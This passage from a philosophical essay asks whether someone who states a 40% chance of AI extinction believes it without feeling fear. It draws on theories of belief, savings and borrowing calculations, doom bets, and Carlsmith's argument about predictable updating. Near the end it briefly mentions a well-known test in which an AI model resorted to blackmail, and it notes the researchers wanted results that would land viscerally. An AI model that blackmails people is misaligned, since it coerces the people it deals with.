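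He also doubts that reasoning to a conclusion is enough to create a lasting belief. In an experiment he describes, Holland and colleagues asked people their opinion of Greenpeace and measured how strongly they held it. A week later they gave the same people a chance to donate, then asked for their opinions again. The original opinion predicted who would donate only when people held it strongly. Among people with weaker opinions, the second opinion matched whether they had just donated, and the experimenters concluded that these people were forming their opinions on the spot from whatever came to mind.

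A dinner guest who says "30%" may be doing the same, and might have said "10%" after a different conversation. The objection has less force against Ana, who has argued for the same figure for years and used it to choose a job. If repeated use makes a belief last, hers should have lasted. Webber is also more confident about desires than beliefs, and he calls part of his account of belief speculative. His point still matters for surveys, which often ask people for a probability they may never have considered.

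### Ramsey on feeling

Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher, was one of the first to work out how to measure degrees of belief by betting. In "Truth and Probability", which he wrote in 1926, he described the degree of a belief as, roughly, "the extent to which we are prepared to act on it". He rejected the idea that a stronger belief comes with a stronger feeling, because the beliefs people hold most firmly often come with hardly any feeling. Nobody feels strongly about things they take for granted, such as the floor holding.

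Ramsey's remark is about the feeling of conviction, which is different from dread, so it excuses Ana's calm less than it seems to. A widow may be certain that her husband is dead without any feeling of conviction, and still be overcome by grief. Ana also doesn't take extinction for granted, since she thinks it probably won't happen. Ramsey does give her a good answer to anyone who says that she can't really believe the 40% because she has no feeling of conviction when she says it. He also directs attention to what she is prepared to do, which is where her sceptical friends think their case is strongest.

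### Would a believer live differently?

The sceptical friends argue as follows.

1. Anyone who believed that there was a 40% chance of extinction by 2050 would live very differently from other people, and would be afraid.
2. Ana lives much as other people do, and is not afraid.
3. So Ana does not believe it.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, and the second premise is roughly right, except for Ana's change of job. The first premise makes a claim about conduct, which we can check with arithmetic, and another about feeling.

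Suppose Ana can draw her pension in 30 years, her savings earn 2% a year after inflation, and there is a 60% chance that humanity survives until then. Each £100 she saves will grow to 100 × 1.02^30, or about £181. With a 60% chance of collecting it, she gets back about £109 on average, slightly more than she put in. If the risk of extinction were 95%, she would get back only about £9 on average, so saving would be a very bad investment.

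Averages leave out the fact that a pound matters more to someone who has few of them. An old woman with no savings needs each pound far more than a well-paid researcher does. Economists often represent this by taking the value of spending an amount c to be its logarithm, ln c, which rises more and more slowly as c grows. Imagine that Ana's working life and retirement are equally long, and that she saves a share s of her income. With a probability q of surviving to retirement, and R as the amount that each pound saved becomes, she should choose the s that makes this as large as possible:

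ln(1 − s) + q × ln(R × s)

Her best choice is the s at which the loss now from saving a little more equals the gain later. That gives 1/(1 − s) = q/s, so s = q/(1 + q), which does not depend on the interest rate.

| Chance of extinction before she retires | Average return on £100 saved | Best share of income to save |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | £181 | 50% |
| 40% | £109 | 37.5% |
| 95% | £9 | about 5% |

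Real people save much less than half their income, partly because they work for longer than they are retired, so the comparison between the rows matters more than the amounts. Someone who moves from no risk to 40% should save about a quarter less, and someone who moves to 95% should save about nine-tenths less. At 40%, Ana's bank statements would look only modestly different from those of someone who expected no risk.

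### Betting on the end of the world

The economist Bryan Caplan thinks that pessimists should borrow as well as save less. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan 2026), he writes that he has never met anyone who expects AI doom and claims to be "massively borrowing" to enjoy their last years, and that people who took the view seriously would obviously do so. He has also found a way to bet on extinction. Nobody could collect afterwards, so the optimist pays first and the pessimist repays with interest if the world survives.

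Yudkowsky accepted such a bet in January 2017. Caplan (2017) paid him $100, and Yudkowsky will owe $200, adjusted for inflation, unless unaligned AI ends the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface then.

Suppose that Yudkowsky would otherwise value money over time at a real interest rate of 2%. Over the 13 years, $100 would grow to 100 × 1.02^13, or about $129, so he should regard $100 in 2017 as worth $129 in 2030. If p is the probability of doom before then, he will repay 200 × (1 − p) on average. The bet is good for him if

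200 × (1 − p) < 129

which means that p must be more than about 0.35. Hinton's 10% to 20% isn't nearly enough. At 20% the average repayment is $160, and someone who refused the bet at those odds would be acting on the belief.

We can't infer what Yudkowsky believed from the 35% threshold. He explained in a comment that he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, while Caplan had won all of his. He wanted to "exploit" this pattern by betting against the survival of the world, and he said the bet did not necessarily express a strong view about the odds. Caplan saw it mainly as a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%, the rate at which $100 doubles in 13 years anyway.

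Another economist, Scott Sumner, asked under Caplan's post how this differed from any other loan, since nobody repays a mortgage after the end of the world either. The objection is strong. If a bank had lent Yudkowsky $100 at 2%, he would have owed $129 in 2030 if the world survived and nothing if it didn't, so the loan beats the bet whether doom is 5% or 95% likely. The threshold therefore applies only to someone who can't borrow at a lower rate and who spends the money before the end. A pessimist may turn Caplan down because a bank offers better terms.

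In 2026 Caplan made a similar bet with Greg Colbourn, a supporter of the campaign group PauseAI, paying him $250 in return for $500 in real terms in 2030. With less than four years to run, Colbourn breaks even, by the same calculation, if the chance of doom by then is about 46%. Ana should refuse these terms, because her 40% covers the whole period to 2050. If she spreads it evenly over 24 years, it comes to about 2.1% a year and only about 8% by 2030.

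Caplan's advice about borrowing applies only in part at this annual risk. If Ana borrows at 5% real interest, each £100 she owes grows to £105 after a year, but there is a 2.1% chance that nobody will be left to repay it. On average she owes about £103, so the loan still costs her money. She has some reason to borrow more than her neighbours do, but not to borrow as much as she can. If the probability of catastrophe by 2050 were 95%, the annual risk would be nearly 12%. The debt would then shrink on average by about 7% a year, and a person who wanted only to enjoy herself should borrow heavily.

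So Caplan's criticism applies to firm pessimists like the writer of the *Slow Guide* far more than to Ana. But these pessimists have ordinary reasons not to borrow. If the world survived, the writer's daughter would grow up with a parent deep in debt. Lenders also ask for collateral. In the comments on *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, a participant said the only loans available to them were backed by cryptocurrency, at about 10% interest. Anyone who has to pledge more than they borrow could instead sell some of those assets and spend the money.

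Not everyone who expects catastrophe wants to spend their last years on pleasure, either. Colbourn took on a debt because he expected catastrophe, and used the money to try to prevent it. Under the terms in that post, the optimist's €10,000 went to PauseAI, and Colbourn or his heirs must pay back €20,000, adjusted for inflation, if any of them are alive at the end of 2027.

The friends also assume that a believer would be afraid, which is false if it allows no exceptions. Nearly everyone believes that they will die, and most people don't feel afraid of it on an ordinary day. The weaker claim that people who expect a disaster are usually afraid may be true, but then Ana's lack of fear makes it less likely that she believes the 40% without proving that she doesn't.

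### What the word "belief" should name

Even if Ana's friends knew everything about her savings, moods and arguments, they might still disagree about whether she believes her stated probability of 40%, because they use the word "believe" differently. Schwitzgebel thinks that in some cases we are free to choose how to use the word, and that we should choose according to what we care about.

His example is Daniel, a graduate student who says with great conviction that low-paid workers deserve at least as much respect as lawyers and professors. He argues about it with his right-wing uncle and makes a point of tipping well. But he automatically defers to people who look successful. When he tells a man clearing tables at a diner that the work is as valuable as philosophy, it sounds false to both of them.

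According to *intellectualism*, sincerely endorsing a claim is enough, or nearly enough, for believing it, so Daniel believes what he says. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen defined belief as a disposition to feel that something is true, "whether or not one is willing to act, speak, or reason accordingly". On the rival view, which Schwitzgebel calls *pragmatism*, a person fully believes something only if they also live accordingly. He argues for pragmatism on the grounds that using the word "belief" this way would serve us best.

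1. "Belief" is among the most important words in philosophy, since theories of action, knowledge and the mind all depend on it.
2. A word that important should name the most important thing that it could plausibly name.
3. How people act, react and think in general matters more than what they would endorse on reflection.
4. So "belief" should name the general pattern, and "judgment" can name the endorsement.

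Schwitzgebel adds that intellectualism makes people too comfortable about themselves. If endorsing equality were enough for believing in it, Daniel could learn that he has this admirable belief just by asking himself. On the pragmatic view, he has to examine how he treats people. Schwitzgebel includes himself among those who need to do this. He also mentions the 16th-century Confucian philosopher Wang Yangming, who thought that people who fail to do what they claim to know is right don't really know it. Schwitzgebel is a little less strict, and would give sincere judgments perhaps half or a quarter of the credit.

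Intellectualists can reply that we can pay attention to people's reactions without calling them part of belief. Gendler kept "belief" for what people endorse and gave the reactions their own name so that philosophers would study them. Schwitzgebel has no objection in principle, but he guesses that philosophers will notice the reactions sooner if "belief" already includes them. He more or less admits that this is a guess about how philosophers read, and a person can reject it without being wrong about Daniel or Ana.

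A better reply starts from something Schwitzgebel concedes. We attribute beliefs partly to report what people would say and partly to predict what they will do. If someone asks Daniel whether he believes in equal respect, the question is usually about equality, so answering "kind of" would give the wrong impression. This concession weakens Schwitzgebel's position more when the belief is a p(doom). A minister who asks Ana whether she believes there is a 40% chance of extinction wants to know about AI. If she replied, "I don't fully believe it, because I sleep too well," the minister would wrongly think she put the risk below 40%.

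The worry about comfort is also weaker in Ana's case. Daniel's opinion makes him look good, whereas few people would choose to believe that everyone may be killed. Ana's opinion can still offer some comfort, since a person may feel that she has faced the truth once she has the right probability, and never consider what it means for her savings or her nephew. Schwitzgebel's advice to examine how one lives would be good for Ana even if she kept using "belief" as Cohen does.

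Other people in Ana's life need the pragmatic sense of belief. A partner deciding whether to have a child with her already knows she will say 40%. The partner wants to know whether she will plan for a child who grows old, or whether the danger will come up every time they talk about schools. "Yes, she believes it" is enough for the minister but almost no help to the partner.

### Four versions of Ana

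None of this casts doubt on Ana's sincerity. Some philosophers, such as John Searle, hold that a person can't sincerely assert something without believing it. On that view, anyone who showed that Ana doesn't believe the 40% would also have shown that she is insincere. Schwitzgebel rejects it, and suggests that sincerity may require only judgment. If so, Ana is sincere as long as she judges the risk to be 40% when she says so, whatever the rest of her life looks like. She is sincere in this sense in each of the following versions:

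- *All her conduct fits.* She left her job, saves about a quarter less than she otherwise would, and mentions the risk when she advises her nephew, but she never feels afraid.
- *Dread only at night.* She behaves in the same way and is calm by day, but she often wakes at three in the morning, terrified.
- *Only her job fits.* She left her old job because of the risk, but everywhere else she plans as if survival were certain, and she feels no fear.
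- *Only her words fit.* She defends the 40% well whenever someone asks, and it has no other effect on her life.

Most of the accounts give a definite answer about each version and explain whatever doesn't fit by a second state, such as an alief or an opposite belief. Tumulty (2014), in *Managing Mismatch Between Belief and Behavior*, argues that a second state isn't always necessary. Her character Frances, under great strain at work, forgets her friend Harry's birthday, although she could have given the date if asked. She fails to do what someone who knew the date would normally do, but not because she believes his birthday is on another day or has decided that he doesn't matter. Tumulty compares this to singing "Tea for Two" badly, which doesn't mean singing some other song well. Likewise, Ana's lack of dread needn't come from a hidden belief that she is safe.

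The table gives each account's most natural verdict on whether Ana believes the 40%. None of these philosophers discusses her.

| Account | All her conduct fits | Dread only at night | Only her job fits | Only her words fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsement is enough (Cohen) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pro-judgment (Gendler, Zimmerman) | Yes | Yes | Yes, though her deliberate plans are hard to explain | Doubtful, because it guides no deliberate choice |
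| In-between belief (Schwitzgebel) | Very nearly | Yes | In between | Barely |
| Shifting credence (Rowbottom) | Yes | Yes by day, perhaps higher at night | At work, but not when she plans | Only while she discusses it |
| Contradictory beliefs (Gertler) | Yes | Yes | Yes, and also that the risk is negligible | Yes, and also that the risk is negligible |
| Alienated belief (Hunter) | Yes | Yes | Mostly no | No |

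Gendler and Zimmerman need not agree with Cohen about the version of Ana whose only sign of belief is what she says. They defend avowals partly because what a person avows guides deliberate choices, but this Ana's avowal guides none. They could reply that it would guide her if she ever connected it with a decision. That is plausible for someone who has never made the connection, but much less so for someone who hears "but you said 40%" from her pension adviser, agrees, and signs the form without another thought.

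Only Schwitzgebel's verdicts weaken gradually as less of Ana's life fits the belief. He comes slightly closer to saying she believes it if she wakes up terrified than if she is never afraid, because the terror suggests that her daytime work was holding the fear back.

Tumulty is kinder to the version of Ana who says she believes the number but shows no other sign of believing it. Tumulty notes that people often attribute attitudes to each other, and to themselves, partly to encourage those attitudes. If someone tells a man searching his bag for a cigarette, "You really want to quit smoking," this is not yet quite true, but hearing it may help make it true. Ana's "I believe it's 40%" could work in the same way, as a commitment to start living by the number. Schwitzgebel agrees that an avowal involves such a commitment, and adds that the speaker then has to live up to it.

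It is hard to tell which version of Ana a real researcher resembles, because for most researchers the public knows only what they say and where they work. Three of the four Anas would say the same things and work in the same place, and the accounts disagree about one of those three.

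## Whether missing fear is evidence against the stated probability

Whichever account of belief is right, Ana's calm could still show that 40% is too high. Her feelings may reflect something that her argument leaves out, much as an experienced nurse may sense that a patient is getting worse before the readings change. In *Predictable updating about AI risk*, Carlsmith (2023) recalls that he once treated his own lack of fear as an important sign that the argument might be weaker than it looked, and spent time trying to bring his feelings and the argument into line. He now gives his lack of fear much less weight.

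### The case for listening to the calm

Carlsmith still thinks that people who say they believe something but don't feel or act like it should "stop and wonder". He also warns that those who urge others to ignore their gut are sometimes trying, knowingly or not, to get past a sound defence. For example, someone who hangs up on a telephone fraudster because the call feels wrong has done well, even if they couldn't find the flaw in the story.

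Gut feelings deserve more trust when a person has had practice with similar cases. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* claims no expertise in AI, but its two writers have spent much of their careers examining predictions of environmental catastrophe. They have learned to expect new risks to look a lot like old ones, and to distrust calculations that make a catastrophe seem precisely measurable. Valentine (2025), in *Consider chilling out in 2028*, describes parents with similar practice. When they were young, people warned them that the air would be unbreathable by the 1970s and that a population collapse would destroy civilisation before the 21st century, so they met each later warning with "This again."

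This kind of practice is less useful for judging extinction. Nobody alive can remember a correct prediction of human extinction, so all the predictions people remember were wrong, however dangerous the past was.

The probability estimates are also unreliable, as the philosopher Carissa Véliz argues in The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026). Nine "expert forecasters" gave a 30.5% chance of AI killing most of humanity by 2200, while a group of 89 superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) and other experts gave a 0.38% chance of AI causing human extinction this century. Véliz concludes that "we are clueless". The two groups were estimating different events over different periods, but that can hardly explain an 80-fold difference. Ana should therefore not be very confident in her 40%. But her calm may be just as badly founded, so it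 isn't necessarily a better guide.

How much the calm should count depends on how differently she would feel if the danger were real and if it were not. Suppose that Ana would have a 20% chance of feeling calm if AI were going to cause extinction, and an 80% chance if it were not. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, would then take her from 40% to

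(0.4 × 0.2) / (0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8) ≈ 14%

But suppose she had a 90% chance of feeling calm in the first case and a 95% chance in the second. The same calculation gives about 39%, so her calm is almost no evidence against her stated probability. The psychological research supports numbers like these, because people tend to stay calm about distant dangers they can't picture, whether or not those dangers are real.

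### Carlsmith's reasons for discounting it

Carlsmith compares himself and his colleagues to young men going off to war. If asked beforehand, the men might have said the trenches would be unpleasant and some of their friends would die. But they set out among flags, smiling relatives and clean uniforms, and their feelings matched the scene. He quotes the AI researcher Katja Grace, who says, "Abstraction is a thing about your mind, and not the world." For example, the Second World War was abstract to people in 1935 because it hadn't happened yet.

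People's feelings about their own deaths also lag behind what they know. Nearly everyone knows they will die, but a doctor's estimate of how many months they have left can still surprise them. Carlsmith doesn't count a person's gut feeling that they won't die as evidence of immortality, and he asks whether their gut has "been keeping up with the longevity literature".

His most direct evidence is that AI systems he had expected still surprised him. Looking back on his reaction to the "Generative Agents" paper, he asked himself what probability he would have given, a year earlier, to seeing such a thing. His answer was "very high", so his feelings had not reflected information he already had. His friend Trevor Levin suggested calling this experience "noticing your non-confusion".

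The soldiers and the dying patient show only that people can be calm about real dangers. To tell whether calm is informative, we also need to know how people feel about false alarms, and Valentine's parents were calm about those. If people are calm about both real dangers and false alarms, their calm is poor evidence in either direction. Carlsmith's surprises support his argument better, because they concern AI and because his explicit expectations had turned out to be right.

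Explicit forecasts about AI have a mixed record, though. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) looks back at *What 2026 Looks Like*, an older forecast in which Kokotajlo predicted that programs for continuing text would become chatbots and then agents, and roughly how much computation the largest training run of 2024 would use. These technical predictions held up, but most of his political, geopolitical and cultural ones did not. A p(doom) depends on both kinds of prediction, because governments and companies might stop a dangerous system from being built. Ana has good reason to trust her argument over her feelings when the question is what machines will be able to do, but less reason when it is how people will respond.

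The kind of calm also matters. Some people feel that an argument is somehow fake, as Carlsmith does with the argument that we live in a computer simulation, and that feeling might come from a flaw they have noticed but can't name. Feeling nothing in particular is much weaker evidence against an argument. Ana's calm seems to be of this second kind, as Carlsmith's may have been in his early years in the field.

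### The same danger judged from far away and close up

Carlsmith thinks that calm people risk making a definite mistake in their probabilities, and he illustrates it with GPT-6, which was years away when he wrote. Imagine someone who is 80% confident that GPT-6 will be "scary smart", whatever that means to them. If it is, they put the chance of doom at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Their overall p(doom) is the average of the two, weighted by how likely each case is:

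0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42

A second person might have the same 80% confidence but feel no threat when she makes the estimate. She accepts that a scary smart GPT-6 would be bad news and raises her estimate a little for that case.

| | Doom if GPT-6 is scary smart | Doom if it isn't | Overall p(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 50% | 10% | 42% |
| Second person, from a distance | 20% | 10% | 18% |

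The second person is consistent so far, because 18% is the right average of her own numbers. But she has a problem if meeting a scary smart GPT-6 would frighten her into saying 50%. Carlsmith shows this with a ticket that pays $100 if doom happens, ignoring the difficulty of collecting. Today he asks her to agree to sell him the ticket for $30 if GPT-6 turns out to be scary smart. She expects the ticket to be worth $20 to her in that case, so she agrees. When GPT-6 arrives and is scary smart, she becomes frightened and values the ticket at $50, but she has promised to sell it for $30.

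If she then bought the ticket back at $50, she would have lost $20 whatever happened to the world. She would lose nothing if GPT-6 was not scary smart, but the other trader could profit in that case too by also betting her $2, at odds of 4 to 1, that it would not be. She should think that bet fair, since she gives an 80% chance that GPT-6 will be scary smart. He would then gain $18 if it was scary smart and $8 if it was not. This is a Dutch book, like Ana's at the pension office.

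Carlsmith thinks he made this mistake himself. His 2021 report put the chance of doom by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that people would build the kind of advanced AI system that could cause it at 65%. Dividing 5% by 65% gives about 8%. His estimates therefore implied that, if he came to face machines that outperform people in science, strategy and persuasion, he would on average put the chance of doom at about 8%. But when he imagined that situation, he expected to be "more than 8% scared". If he had expected to put the chance at 20%, for example, his 2021 estimate should have been 0.65 × 0.2, or 13%.

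Ana can check her number in this way without feeling any fear. If she thinks there is an 80% chance that somebody will build superintelligence by 2050, and that extinction is impossible without it, her 40% implies a 50% chance of extinction once it exists. She then has to ask whether she would still say 50% on the day it was built. The question is useful because it replaces one vague estimate with two more definite ones, and her answer could be lower than 50% as easily as higher.

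### How much more worried a person can expect to become

By the same reasoning, Carlsmith concludes that people should put at most a 1/x chance on their credence ever growing x-fold. For example, they should never think it more than 50% likely that their p(doom) will double, or more than 10% likely that it will grow tenfold.

The rule uses the same averaging as the example of Ana's safety test. Let p be the current credence, and let r be the chance that it will rise to at least x × p. Even if the credence falls to zero in every other case, the average of the later credences is at least r × x × p. Since that average has to equal p, r can't be more than 1/x. One commenter on *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* doubts that a p(doom) would move randomly as some mathematical models assume, but the 1/x rule requires only that the average later credence equal p.

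The rule restricts people with very low estimates most. The philosopher David Thorstad once put the risk at 0.00002%, or one in five million, and later called that too generous. Anyone with that estimate should think there is at most a one in 50,000 chance that it will ever reach 1%. A sceptic who expects GPT-6 to be impressive, and suspects that an impressive GPT-6 would raise their estimate to 1%, can't consistently hold so low an estimate now. The same applies to someone who waits for academic approval before worrying. If they see a 10% chance that a leading journal will publish the argument, and publication would raise their estimate to 1%, it should already be at least 0.1%.

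The limit also applies to pessimists. *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* gives perhaps a 3% chance that things go well, so its writer should give at most a 10% chance to ever reaching 30%. The rule allows quite large changes for Ana, who is at 40% and can give up to a 50% chance to one day reaching 80%.

People can rationally expect to become more worried, as long as the rise is small enough. In an example Grace suggested to Carlsmith, people in a boat going down a river think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill them, so their credence in dying is 8%. A mile down, they will pass a sign if there is no waterfall. Most likely they will see no sign, and their credence will rise to 10%. They can predict this rise but can't rationally raise their credence in advance, because there is a 20% chance of a sign that takes the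 risk to zero. If they saw no sign and jumped to 50%, they would have made a mistake, either then or earlier.

Ana's reaction to the new model last spring fits this pattern. Suppose she had been 90% sure that it would do the task, and that a failure would have lowered her p(doom) to 31%. Its success should then have raised her estimate from 40% to 41%, since 0.9 × 41 + 0.1 × 31 = 40. She told her colleague that it was still 40%, which is close enough, because nobody can estimate p(doom) to within a percentage point. Her jolt was no reason to give a higher number.

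On some days Carlsmith can't see how things could go well, and on others he can hardly remember the argument and finds the scenario oddly specific. One reader of his essay calculated how unlikely such swings should be if credences follow the rules of probability. A rise from 20% to 30% in the credence in catastrophe can have at most a 2/3 chance of happening. A fall back to 20% can have at most a 7/8 chance, because it raises the credence in survival from 70% to 80%. Ten rises, each followed by a fall, should therefore have less than a 0.5% chance, yet people whose credences swing with their moods expect them. Grace suggested to Carlsmith that people can keep only some of the evidence in mind at once, so their credence depends on which part they remember.

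Carlsmith thinks someone who said 0.1% last year and now believes 10% should simply say "oops" rather than keep to the low estimate to stay consistent with their past self.

### After GPT-6

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) quotes the company's president, Greg Brockman, calling it a "generational leap" and saying he personally believes OpenAI has reached artificial general intelligence. So the event in Carlsmith's example has arguably happened. A search found nobody who compared their feelings about GPT-6 with a number they wrote down beforehand.

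Some reactions resemble the ones he predicted. A columnist in TechRadar's *GPT-6 is here, but what if we just said 'no thanks'* had always found Skynet, the murderous computer system in the *Terminator* films, ridiculous, but became worried by news of the model. The columnist had never made a forecast, though, so the reaction can't show an inconsistency, and it was partly a response to alarming press reports, not to using GPT-6. The reactions that The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, collected at the launch included alarm but also the suggestion that people had got used to such things.

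Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic that month, offers an explanation close to Carlsmith's. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026), he thinks some developers who believe AI could kill everyone carry on because they haven't "internalized" the risk. He thinks his resignation drew a huge public response because the cyberattacks of the preceding months had brought out a "latent understanding" people already had. But the attacks were also new evidence, so anyone whose estimate of the risk rose in September 2026 may have been responding rationally to them. Only a forecast made before the summer could show how much of that rise they should have expected.

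The mathematician Timothy Gowers came closer to examining his own calm in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026). He writes that his "anxiety of choice" had been climate change. He knew that many intelligent people disagreed, and that he had thought much less about extinction by AI. When a colleague asked him to advise a new institute for AI safety, he agreed because he didn't know how worried he ought to be. He attributed his lack of worry to where his attention had been, and decided to go through the arguments.

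### When fear is the worse guide

Carlsmith's ticket example assumes that the frightened estimate of 50% is better than the calm estimate of 20%, though he admits this may be wrong. Someone with a phobia of flying can predict that they will think a crash much more likely once on board. They shouldn't raise their estimate now to match, because their fear will come from the phobia, not from anything they learn about the plane.

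On AI, Carlsmith generally trusts his future self, who will have seen much more. He accepts that if he meets advanced AI and finds it less frightening than he expected, he should count that as evidence too. But one of his comparisons weakens the case for deferring to fear. He says that a journalist may have the accurate casualty count, while the soldier on the ground knows what a casualty means. If being close to a danger mostly teaches people how bad it is, it gives them a reason to care more about a 20% risk without raising their estimate to 50%. The countdown experiments, in which fear hardly varied with probability, also suggest that fear is a poor guide to how likely a danger is.

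Fear also depends on how other people present a danger. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team on a well-known test in which an AI model resorted to blackmail. The researcher said the point was to have results "visceral enough to land with people", including policymakers who had never thought about the risk. The result may be a fair warning, but people it frightened were responding partly to a scene chosen for its effect. Sharp (2026), in *Some of All Fears*, thinks that worry about AI is rational and that the public conversation in the ten days before he wrote, in mid-September, was absurd.

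Low mood can also raise the stated probability. The *Slow Guide* reports, from personal experience, that depression seems to make every prediction gloomier. It also describes being drawn towards certainty of doom, because uncertainty is harder to bear and bad news hurts less when there is no hope left to lose. Hinton's darker outlook on his bad days is a milder example. So if calm is a reason to doubt an estimate, despair is at least as good a reason.

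Valentine goes further and suggests that some people's dread of AI comes from very early emotional pain, which affects how they see the whole world. He grants that the danger may be real, and that his explanation is hard to test and may be wrong. He proposes that people who expect doom reconsider if 2028 arrives and things feel much as they did in 2025. The first reply to *Consider chilling out in 2028* objects that most people who expect transformative AI soon think it will most likely arrive between about 2032 and 2037, so an uneventful 2028 would give them little reason to reconsider.

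A calculation in Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* supports the reply. Suppose there is a 50% chance that every new weapon sent to Ukraine carries a 2% risk of a nuclear strike, and a 50% chance that none of them carries any risk. After three weapons and no strike, the chance that the weapons are dangerous falls only to 48.5%. Quiet years should likewise reduce Ana's estimate only gradually if she thinks the danger in each year is small. Weber's card experiments suggest that her fear may have fallen much more.

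### What it costs to feel the danger

Nathan, a student, wrote *A note of caution on believing things on a gut level* in reply to Carlsmith on the EA Forum, a website for the effective altruism movement. About six months earlier, his gut feelings had come to match his beliefs about AI and his belief that he would die, probably well before he wanted to. He became depressed and lost much of his motivation to work. He cared more about saving himself and less about helping others. He put off his exams, expected a lower mark in his degree, and ran his university's effective altruism group badly.

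He cautions that this may not apply to other people. He had a history of obsessive rumination, and other difficulties at the time probably made him more vulnerable to depression. He had also always been good at acting on beliefs he didn't feel, so he had little to gain from feeling them. Another commenter knew of other people whose mental health had suffered in the same way.

Carlsmith answered that the practical question of how to treat one's gut feelings is separate from what they show about the truth. He had made the same distinction in his essay, where he warned that making horrible things vivid isn't always productive. Most of what Nathan reports bears only on the practical question. His depression is a reason for some people not to seek out the fear, but it doesn't make a 40% estimate any more or less accurate.

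He thinks that, on balance, feeling his beliefs made him worse at forming true ones. He says that he examined his beliefs about AI much more closely and now has somewhat better opinions on AI safety, but that he became less clear-headed in general and much worse at comparing the importance of different problems. This is one person's judgment of his own thinking, made soon after a bad period, so it can't show that calm people usually estimate better. It does count against assuming that Ana's estimate would improve if she became afraid.

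Nathan suggests that people who can act on a belief without feeling it may do better to leave it unfelt, though he stresses that he isn't asking anyone to change their beliefs. Ana acted on her belief this way when she changed her job. She hasn't yet done so with her pension, but there she needs to work out the numbers more than she needs to feel afraid.
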